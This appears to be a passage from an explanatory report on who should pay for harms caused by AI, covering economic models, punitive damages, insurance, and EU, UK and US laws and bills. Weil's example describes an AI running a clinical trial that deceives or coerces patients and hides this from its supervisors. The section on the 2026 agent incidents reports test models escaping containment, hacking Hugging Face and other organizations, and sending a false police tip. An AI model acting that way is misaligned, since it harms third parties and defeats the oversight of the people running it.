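In the first two rows, the best policy uses both rules. The regulator can require less because liability makes the more dangerous firms do more than the minimum. In the last row, liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the minimum, so it adds nothing to regulation.

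The risk of a developer's AI deleting files probably resembles the first row, while the risk of it causing a catastrophe is probably closer to the last. The case for regulating catastrophic risks is even stronger if developers underestimate them. In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the danger that firms don't, and can correct for their optimism by requiring more care.

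### A minimum standard when courts are unpredictable

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found another reason to combine liability with regulation, one that applies even to firms that can pay for all the harm they cause. They start from Craswell and Calfee's point that firms take too little care when the standard of care is very uncertain, and too much when it is slightly uncertain. A working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), gives genetic engineering as an example of a technology with great uncertainty. AI seems similar.

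A regulatory minimum helps by ruling out the most lenient standards a court might set. Suppose a developer can spend nothing, $50,000 or $100,000 on testing, which leaves an expected harm of $500,000, $300,000 or $200,000 respectively. The $100,000 program is best for society. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would require no testing, a 30% chance that it would require the $50,000 program, a 10% chance that it would require the $100,000 program and a 10% chance that it would require a more expensive one.

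| Developer's expected cost | $50,000 program | $100,000 program |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $110,000 | $120,000 |
| Liability and a $50,000 minimum | $170,000 | $140,000 |

With liability alone, the developer buys the cheaper program. If a regulator makes that program compulsory, the developer already meets the requirement, but it learns that no court will accept less. This doubles the probability of each remaining standard a court might apply, so the chance that a court would find the cheaper program inadequate rises from 20% to 40%. The developer therefore switches to the $100,000 program.

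Kolstad and colleagues therefore recommend setting the minimum below the efficient level of care, because fear of liability will lead firms to exceed the minimum. A minimum at the efficient level would lead them to take too much care. If firms are already too careful, any minimum that affects their expectations makes matters worse.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the regulator enforces the minimum perfectly and that the firm revises its beliefs about courts as the example describes. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found a gap in the proof, which they closed by assuming that the court's view of proper care is unrelated to the chance of an accident and that damages equal the average harm. Because the model leaves out bankruptcy, it supports a combination of rules only for harms that a developer can pay for, and Shavell's model is the better guide to catastrophes.

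### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which compensation would not be feasible, which Weil calls uninsurable risks. Weil would still keep liability at the center of AI policy. When a smaller accident reveals an uninsurable risk, the developer would pay for that risk through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation.

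In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug has trouble recruiting patients honestly. Instead of reporting this to its human supervisors, it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some become ill. The injuries are small enough for a court to handle, but they show that the developer released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal. A system with broader goals might have done far more damage.

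Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages that each victim would receive:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

- N is the expected harm from uninsurable risks when the developer released the system.
- C_P is the victim's own compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected.
- E_P measures how much precautions against this kind of injury also reduce the uninsurable risk, and E_A is the average for all compensable injuries. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the uninsurable risk, E_P is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, E_P is 0.2.

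For the developer with $10 billion, N is $200 million. Suppose its system also has a 10% chance of injuring 20 patients, each owed $1 million in compensation. The expected compensable harm is $2 million. If E_P equals E_A, each patient receives half of N, or $100 million, and the awards total $2 billion. The developer has a 10% chance of paying this, so its expected punitive damages are $200 million, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. Halving the catastrophic risk would now save the developer $100 million instead of $500,000, so the $50 million of safety work is worth buying.

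The result depends on how courts measure C_T. Weil suggests that they could base it mostly on the compensable harm the system has actually done, which here would be $20 million rather than $2 million. The awards would then total only $200 million and the developer would expect to pay $20 million, so the safety work would no longer be worth its cost.

Estimating N is much harder. Weil suggests listing the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then using tests to estimate whether it is capable of each one and how likely it is to do it. The total would be a lower bound, because it would leave out anything the testers had not thought of. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, each patient's punitive damages would fall from $100 million to $1 million.

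Weil says explicitly that the jury would also have to estimate the risk as it appeared before the accident, but warning jurors about hindsight made almost no difference in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment. American constitutional law could be another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the ratio in this example is 100 to one.

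When the risk is very large, the developer again cannot pay. Weil considers a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, N is $80 billion, even without counting future generations. A developer with $10 billion could not pay that.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents and leave the large risk in place. The formula partly discourages this, because halving the chance of injuring patients would double the punitive damages for each injury. But if the developer cut that chance from 10% to 1%, the awards would have to total $20 billion, twice what it owns, so its expected payment would fall by about half. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that companies could have strong incentives to eliminate small accidents without doing much about catastrophes.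 To counter this, Weil would give the E_P term a lot of weight, so that developers pay most for the accidents most closely tied to the larger danger. Weil accepts that the proposal does not work if a catastrophe would come without a smaller accident first.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurer can charge for a risk every year, before any accident happens. Suppose a startup with $1 billion in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $15 billion of harm. Without insurance, it expects to lose $1 million a year, so it won't spend $4 million on monitoring that would halve the risk. If the law required it to insure the full $15 billion, its premium would be at least $15 million a year, and the monitoring could save it $7.5 million. The law has to require the insurance because the startup, like a user with few assets, has little reason to buy it.

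Like insured users, the startup might become less careful if the insurer could not check its precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm on balance. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

Trout argues that insurers can help only where something already distorts firms' decisions about safety and insurers can correct it. They must also do enough to outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages, for instance by inspecting the firm, making it bear part of each loss or refusing to cover it. How well they do this depends on the type of risk, firm and insurer, and on how the insurance market is organized. The record is mixed. Car insurers jointly fund research into safer vehicles, but other insurers have competed for customers by charging too little, or have encouraged firms to hide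 information that could help someone sue them.

In frontier AI, Trout sees the most potential for insurance against catastrophes that harm people other than customers. Developers are racing for market share, their founders tend to be optimistic, and each pays for safety research that its competitors can copy. One specialized insurer covering all the major developers could fund that research and would not have to undercut rivals. Trout would prefer a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own, because they would share the cost of each other's accidents. Under this proposal, the law would require insurance only for catastrophes, and a developer could not meet the requirement with its own insurance company. Trout also favors liability without fault, which gives insurers less room to help developers argue that they should not have to pay.

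Current insurance is almost the reverse of this. In December 2025, Trout reported that ordinary business policies probably covered most small losses from AI, such as those from false information or copyright violations. Few of these policies mentioned AI, so insurers could dispute claims, although courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the customer's favor. Insurers were also adding exclusions for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, had announced generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies in 2026. Catastrophes were mostly uninsured already, because policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit how much insurers pay for each claim.

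Even a willing insurance industry could not cover the worst cases. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in surplus funds, a small fraction of the estimated cost of COVID-19. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay $20 billion themselves, so insurance would do little to fix their inability to pay for larger harms. It would do more for startups, whose assets are mostly intangible and would be hard to sell in bankruptcy. Trout counted Anthropic among these startups when its revenue was about $2 billion a year, but noted that revenue was growing quickly.

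The usual objection is that insurers have no loss data for pricing an AI catastrophe. Van der Merwe and colleagues think such risks might be uninsurable. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* replies that nuclear insurers had the same problem and dealt with it by modeling how accidents could happen and sending engineers to inspect plants. This answer is reasonable for risks that engineers understand but weaker for AI, because a reactor stays much the same for decades, while a developer may replace its model several times a year.

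Insurers have one advantage over other outside reviewers, because an insurer that overlooks a danger may have to pay for the harm. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) objects to proposals that would let developers choose which private organization certifies their safety. Under such proposals, a certifier wins customers by being lenient.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that, for risks no insurer can cover, the government charge developers a fee based on the risk they create. A survey of experts, including the developers' own, would set the fee, using a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. Unlike punitive damages, the fee doesn't require a smaller accident first, and the government collects it while the developer can still pay. But it depends even more on the estimate of N, and there are no injured patients to show that the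 danger was real.

### The nuclear model

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private companies were reluctant to build reactors that might cause more damage than they could pay for. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments largely settle in advance how an accident will be paid for. Each reactor's operator has to carry insurance, which also covers suppliers and anyone else whom a court holds liable. If the damage exceeds that insurance, the operators of all the other large reactors contribute to a common fund. The law caps total liability, and after a serious accident the operator gives up most of its legal defenses.

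*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes applying this model to AI. The developer alone would be liable, regardless of fault, for any event that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would have to insure against this liability up to a cap.

A liability cap weakens the incentive to take care if it is below the possible harm. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm and could halve the risk for $30 million. This would prevent $50 million of expected harm, but with a $20 billion cap it would save the developer and its insurer only $10 million. The paper argues that liability is always limited, because no company can pay more than it has, and that a cap well above the developer's assets raises that limit if the developer must insure the whole amount. Without insurance, a developer worth $5 billion would save only $2.5 million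 by taking the same precaution.

The paper suggests that raising the cap far above $200 billion would lead developers to do less without making them more careful. But a $200 billion cap is already ten times what Trout later estimated a company could insure. The government or other developers would have to cover the rest.

Developers could supply some of that money by pooling the loss. The proposal on Oxford Law Blogs would make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay. Each would then have a reason to watch the others. Nuclear operators watch each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took the matter to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and top executives lost their jobs.

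That record is encouraging, but it doesn't show that liability made reactors safe. The industry also had a powerful regulator and feared that one more accident like Three Mile Island would turn the public against every plant. AI developers have less reason to prevent each other's accidents, since they compete for customers and might gain business from a competitor's disgrace.

Making only the developer liable also has the same weakness as naming a single payer in the two-firm example. Deployers would have no reason to add safeguards against a catastrophe unless a contract required them to.

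### Whether large payments would stop useful releases

All of these remedies make releasing a powerful model more expensive, and some of the releases they prevent would have done more good than harm. Suppose a model would earn its developer $150 million, give other people $100 million of benefits they do not pay for, and cause $200 million of expected catastrophic harm. Society would gain $50 million from the release, but a developer that had to pay for all of the expected harm would cancel it. If the benefits to other people were worth only $20 million, cancelling would be the right decision. A jury setting punitive damages would estimate the harm but not the benefits, so it could not tell these cases apart.

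Unpredictable awards may discourage even more releases than large but predictable ones. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, show that the risk of court mistakes keeps firms from entering a market or innovating. When an innovation benefits society more than it benefits the firm, it can be better to set safety standards in advance and reduce, or sometimes eliminate, the liability of firms that meet them. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of reducing liability this way for AI, because a developer protected from lawsuits has less reason to exceed the standard while safety methods are still improving.

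Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability would also hurt potential victims if it raised their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety was worth. This argument is weaker for catastrophes than for everyday accidents, because victims' own insurers could not cover a catastrophe either.

Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules. Weil notes that a foreign developer would still be liable for injuries in the United States, but that victims might have trouble collecting damages if it kept few assets there. Treaties requiring countries to enforce each other's judgments would help, though not if the developer was a government, since governments can often refuse to be sued.

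## Which AI laws and bills name the responsible party, and which leave it to the court?

Most AI rules that legislatures have passed so far concern everyday harms, such as car crashes and unfair hiring decisions, rather than catastrophes. Britain and the European Union have gone furthest in naming the responsible party in advance. Colorado and California largely leave the question to the courts, and Congress has produced many bills but passed no general law on AI liability.

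### One company responsible for each self-driving car

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a car before it can legally drive itself on public roads, and one company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must take responsibility for it. This will usually be the carmaker or the developer of the driving software. The company must keep the car safe and lawful while it is authorised, and must have enough money to do so. The regulator can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. The person in the driver's seat commits no offence if the car drives badly on its own, but must take over when the car signals them to.

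A separate 2018 law governs compensation. If a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, even if nobody proves carelessness. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as a developer whose software was defective. The victim knows in advance who will pay, but the developer's share may still depend on a later dispute. This could encourage investment in safety, because an insurer that has paid for hundreds of crashes is better placed than any one victim to show that the software keeps making the same mistake. Owners still have a reason to be careful, because an insurer can limit its cover if they altered the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety.

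In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The scheme would be hard to copy for AI agents. A car has a registration number and a maker, but the agent that deleted the bakery's files combined one company's model with another's service, and no government had to approve it first.

### Software as a product in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer must pay if a defect in its product injures someone, even if the manufacturer was careful. Software now counts as a product, and the directive treats an AI system's developer as its manufacturer, along with any deployer that substantially modifies the system. If a defective model makes a deployer's product dangerous, the victim can collect the whole loss from either company. Neither company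 can avoid the victim's claim by contract.

Courts still have to decide whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, but the directive makes a defect easier to prove. A court presumes that the product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if the company refuses a court order to disclose evidence. A developer therefore gains less by keeping its training secret than it would if the victim had to prove everything.

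After the sale, a software developer is also still liable for defects that its updates create, or that it fails to fix with a safety update, as long as it controls the product. This gives it a reason to keep repairing older models, though an exemption like the one for old American aircraft might remove that reason.

The incentive is weaker for hazards that nobody knows about, because a developer escapes liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states can drop this defence in some cases, but where it applies, developers have less reason to research unknown hazards than the asbestos companies had under *Beshada*.

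The directive also protects only individuals. A person who lost family photographs to the filing service could claim, but the bakery could not claim for its sales records because it used them for business. A deployer with only business customers may therefore see little change in what it expects to pay.

Businesses like the bakery must rely on each country's general law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier. Courts would still have judged fault, but victims could have obtained evidence about high-risk systems, and courts could sometimes have presumed that a company's carelessness had caused what its AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Opponents had argued that the product directive and the EU's AI Act were enough. Axel Voss,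 the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. That July, in a study for the Parliament, the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini went further than the proposal and recommended strict liability for high-risk AI.

No replacement appears to have followed. Meanwhile, national courts have to decide who is responsible for AI under existing law, as a German court did in June 2026 in a case about Google's AI summaries.

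### What AI companies put in their contracts

AI companies also allocate responsibility in advance through contracts. They promise customers much more protection against copyright claims than against other harms. Microsoft's 2023 promise to cover copyright claims applies only if the customer used the filters built into the product, so customers have a reason to keep that precaution on. OpenAI made a similar promise to its business customers two months later.

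For other losses, OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the past year. A business using the service under those terms also had to cover OpenAI's costs if an outsider sued over that use. An accounting firm that used ChatGPT under those terms to sort the bakery's files would therefore have had to reimburse OpenAI for anything a court ordered OpenAI to pay the bakery.

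The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on advanced AI, argues that developers use such contracts to push liability onto small companies that have little ability to test or fix the model. A defender of the contracts could answer that deployers accept the risk in return for a lower price, as Coase would expect, but this depends on whether the deployer had a real chance to bargain. A startup that clicks "accept" on standard terms has little such chance, so its position is closer to Claus Henningsen's when he bought his Plymouth than to that of Coase's farmer.

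An indemnity from a small company is also worth at most what that company owns. Suppose a court orders a developer to pay $10 million, and a deployer with $2 million has promised to cover it. The developer recovers at most $2 million and bears at least $8 million itself. These contracts should therefore weaken a developer's incentive to prevent small harms more than its incentive to prevent large ones.

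The Future of Life Institute offers a model state law that would void contracts shifting a frontier developer's liability to others. Courts could hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each one's share depending on its contribution to the harm. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably.

### Colorado divides the fault by conduct

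Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The old law would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination, assess the impact of their systems and run risk management programs. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops all three requirements. From January 2027, it applies to software that influences decisions about people in seven areas, including jobs, home purchases, loans, insurance and health care. If someone sues over such a decision under the state's discrimination laws, the court divides the fault between the developer and the deployer according to their conduct. The law would not help the bakery, because its case doesn't involve discrimination.

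Suppose a hiring tool rejects an applicant because of her age and a court awards her $200,000. If the court puts 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the employer, they owe $120,000 and $80,000. Each can reduce its share by taking more care, which neither could do under a fixed split. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, predicts that companies may do the testing that Colorado no longer requires so that they can prove they took reasonable care.

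The law also stops companies from passing their own share of the damages to each other. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* quotes the clause, which voids a promise to cover a company for damages resulting from its "own acts or omissions". A developer could not make employers that buy its tool pay for the developer's carelessness, but an employer could apparently still have the developer promise to cover losses that are the developer's fault.

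Lawyers disagree about what happens if one of the companies cannot pay. Goodwin reads the law as ruling out joint and several liability. Dupree and Bates (2026), in *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, read it as adding none beyond what existing law provides. If the employer went bankrupt, the applicant would get $120,000 on Goodwin's reading. On Dupree and Bates's reading, she might get the full $200,000 from the developer if existing law allowed it, which would give developers more reason to check who buys their tools.

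A weakness in the law is that the developer owes nothing if the employer used the tool in a way the developer did not intend. Goodwin expects developers to define the intended uses clearly in their contracts. This helps employers, but it also gives developers a cheap alternative to testing. Suppose testing the tool for bias when it rejects applicants automatically would cost $50,000. The developer could instead write in the contract that the tool is only for ranking applicants whom a person will then review. An employer that lets the tool reject applicants automatically anyway bears the whole loss, although it may have no way to examine how the developer trained the tool.

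The attorney general alone enforces the law's other requirements, such as telling people that software influenced a decision. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies usually get 60 days to fix a problem first, at least until 2030. Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for three years, which may help a court that has to divide the fault.

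### California removes one excuse

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, does even less to settle who pays. It only bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, blame other parties or show that they took ordinary care, according to the website Humanoid Liability.

The effect on safety investment is probably small, because a well-advised company would not have expected that argument to win. The effect could be larger in front of a jury, because about a third of the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment put some of the fault on the AI system itself. A deployer that hoped jurors would do this now has a little more reason to add a confirmation step.

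### The 2026 agent incidents

Liability became a national issue in the United States after AI agents broke into other organizations' computers. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes the best-known case, the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and cut them off from the internet except for one link through another company's software. The models found a flaw in that software and escaped. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, where they carried out about 17,000 actions.

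OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own test records. Anthropic found that its models had got into the systems of three organizations, two of which had not noticed. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left some test environments online.

At a Senate hearing on September 30, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, pointed to later attacks on the Commerce Department, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing.

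### Why the Trump administration prefers lawsuits

The administration has mostly relied on existing law and voluntary promises. In June, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. On September 29, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

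*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that AI would be safest if its creators were "liable for what they build and generate". After the false police tip, a new White House task force warned AI companies to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, without saying what would happen if they didn't.

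The case for this position is reasonable. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, and liability lets them choose their own precautions. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that the common law can adapt to new situations, and that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair business practices could already support civil cases. Many Republicans also fear that new rules would help China, an argument Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst made at the hearing.

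But the administration's position on developers is somewhat inconsistent. The Fulcrum summarizes a "light-touch" federal framework, apparently the White House's, under which developers would not be responsible when someone else misuses their tools. If a user without money asks a model to help with a fraud, that framework would protect the company Bessent wants to hold liable.

Federal rules could also weaken the state law that these lawsuits depend on. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. The effect on these lawsuits would depend largely on whether such a law still allowed ordinary negligence claims. The policy writer Dean Ball has drafted a statute that tries to preserve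 those claims. It would set one national framework for developers but keep the states' common law.

### Whether existing law reaches the incidents

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended an attack on Hugging Face. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports Gabriel Weil's warning that nobody might be liable today when an AI agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it.

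Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think the hacking law might already apply. One of its clauses covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a hacking model with its safeguards disabled and a link to the outside world could be reckless. They also cite a 1991 ruling that upheld the conviction of a man whose program had copied itself across university and military computers without further instructions from him.

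This argument has a gap, because the recklessness standard in that clause applies only to the damage, and the access must be intentional. The man in the 1991 case deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, while OpenAI was trying to keep its models contained. No court has yet ruled on how the law applies to a frontier AI model.

The gap matters less for compensation than for punishment. Negligence does not require intent, so Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for poor containment without using the hacking law. But as in most AI cases, few precedents show how careful a developer has to be or how courts will split the blame between a developer and the business that ran the agent.

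### The Hawley and Murphy bill on hacking by agents

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, want to amend the hacking law to cover both developers and operators (deployers or users) of AI agents. In the fullest account of their AI Agent Accountability Act, 葉 reports that a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

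Roll Call describes the standard differently, as reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users. The difference matters for safety investment because a recklessness standard would require less of developers and give them some reason not to look for dangers. A developer that skips a containment check all its competitors run has probably failed to take reasonable precautions, but it was reckless only if it knew about the danger and ignored it.

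Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. That threat could deter them even when damages cannot because the company could never pay for the harm. But companies might run fewer tests of hacking ability, which are a safety precaution, if they feared prosecution whenever one went wrong. OpenAI's and Anthropic's July incidents happened during such tests.

It was unclear in early October whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had, but a day later LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to do so. The bill does not appear to have advanced since.

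### Proposals for strict liability

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. It would make developers pay for harm their agents cause, even if the developers took reasonable care. Wu (2026) notes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue, which would help victims like the bakery. Of the American proposals, it comes closest to naming a single payer in advance. It should give developers a reason to invest in training that a court could not judge, and to hold back agents they cannot make safe. It would give deployers and users less reason to be careful, unless developers passed some of the cost on to them by contract.

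At the Senate hearing, Ohm suggested a narrower rule that would make developers and deployers strictly liable only when a cyberattack by an AI agent leads to serious injury or death. It would also give other victims of such attacks a clearer right to sue.

Supporters of strict liability argue that carelessness is hard to prove when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. The Future of Life Institute uses this argument to support a model bill that would apply strict liability only to catastrophes. By contrast, The Fulcrum describes a framework that warns Congress against open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits.

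### The AI LEAD Act

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, is the bill with the most detailed rules on who pays. It would let victims sue developers in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken warranties or dangerous defects. It counts training, the choice of training data and "unexpected skills or behaviors" as design, which would settle whether poor alignment training is part of the product. As under the 1998 Restatement, a victim who blames the design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative existed.

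Financial loss would count as harm under the bill, unlike in many American negligence cases, so the bakery would have a better claim. However, the bill gives the right to sue to attorneys general and to "an individual", so it is unclear whether an incorporated bakery could itself sue.

The bill's definitions differ from the usual ones. The company that built the filing service would probably count as a developer, because it designed the service. The accounting firm would be a "deployer", which includes anyone who operates an AI system for their own business. A deployer is normally liable only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss any deployer that did neither.

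If the developer is insolvent or out of reach of American courts, the deployer owes whatever the developer would have owed. This reverses residual manufacturer liability, because the customer covers what the manufacturer cannot be made to pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital can buy an AI system from a solvent American developer for $40,000 a year, or use a free model from a foreign company that American courts cannot reach. Defects in either one would cause an expected $60,000 of harm a year. The American developer would pay for that harm, so its system would cost the hospital $40,000 a year, while the free model would cost it an expected $60,000 in liability. The hospital would choose the American system or test the free model much more thoroughly. If nobody could collect for the foreign model's defects, the hospital would choose the free model and patients would bear the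 harm.

The bill does less to encourage users to be careful when the developer can pay. The accounting firm would owe nothing under the bill for giving a vague instruction or failing to keep a backup. State negligence law might still apply, since the bill overrides only state laws that conflict with it. The bill's rule on shared fault is also confusing, because it would make each party "jointly and severally liable" but only for the portion of the harm its own conduct caused, which sounds more like proportionate liability.

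The bill would bar developers from using contracts to waive a deployer's rights or to unreasonably limit their own liability. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Senator Hawley's office presents the bill as a way to make companies design their systems safely instead of rushing them to market. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), run by lawyers who defend manufacturers, objects that the bill would have Congress declare that chatbots have harmed people before any court has found a company liable. It also notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. That omission may not matter much for AI, because every copy of a model usually matches the developer's plan.

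### Safe harbours for developers

Other bills would protect developers that meet certain conditions. Under the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, a developer would not be liable for its AI's errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses the system to serve a client. The text on Congress.wiki would require the developer to publish the system's known limitations and ways of failing, and keep that information up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

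Supporters of the RISE Act argue that doctors already have a duty to check the tools they use and need good information to do so. De Chiara and colleagues' model partly supports this, because in it a developer that is not liable invests in accuracy only if doctors can see how accurate its system is. The bill would therefore work well only if the published documents let doctors compare systems. A long list of possible failures without error rates would be of little use to doctors, even if it met the legal requirement.

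Critics can also point out that the developer must publish only the limitations it knows about. A company that tests less has less to disclose, and keeps its protection as long as its ignorance isn't reckless. Patients would still have a claim against a careless doctor, but might recover nothing if the doctor reasonably trusted a bad system.

### What companies have changed so far

There appears to be no documented case of a company changing its safety spending because of one of these rules. The main reason is that most of them are not yet law or have only just taken effect. (The last column is a prediction from theory.)

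| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Whose safety investment it should affect most |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Passed, full scheme planned for 2027 | Carmakers and developers of driving software |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after December 9 | Developers and deployers that serve consumers |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Developers and deployers of decision software |
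| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | All parties, but only slightly |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Not law | Developers and operators of agents that can hack |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Developers |
| AI LEAD Act | Not law | Developers, and customers of developers that cannot pay |
| RISE Act | Not law | Professional users, and developers' documentation |

Bills that Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

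Companies have changed some practices for reasons other than new liability rules. Anthropic searched its test records after OpenAI's disclosure, before any such rule existed. Lawyers' advice may also be changing what companies write down. Cohen and colleagues recommend that a company testing a model with reduced safeguards record its risk assessment, its containment measures and who approved the decision, because this record can help defend it against a charge of recklessness. Writing a risk assessment may lead someone to notice that a test environment is still connected to the internet, but a company could also follow the advice without making the test any safer.

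The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of the House introduced in July, would require companies to report some incidents and preserve evidence, including the model itself, according to Representative Lieu's office. These records would help investigators find out what happened, whoever the law makes liable, and would make it easier to divide the fault afterward.
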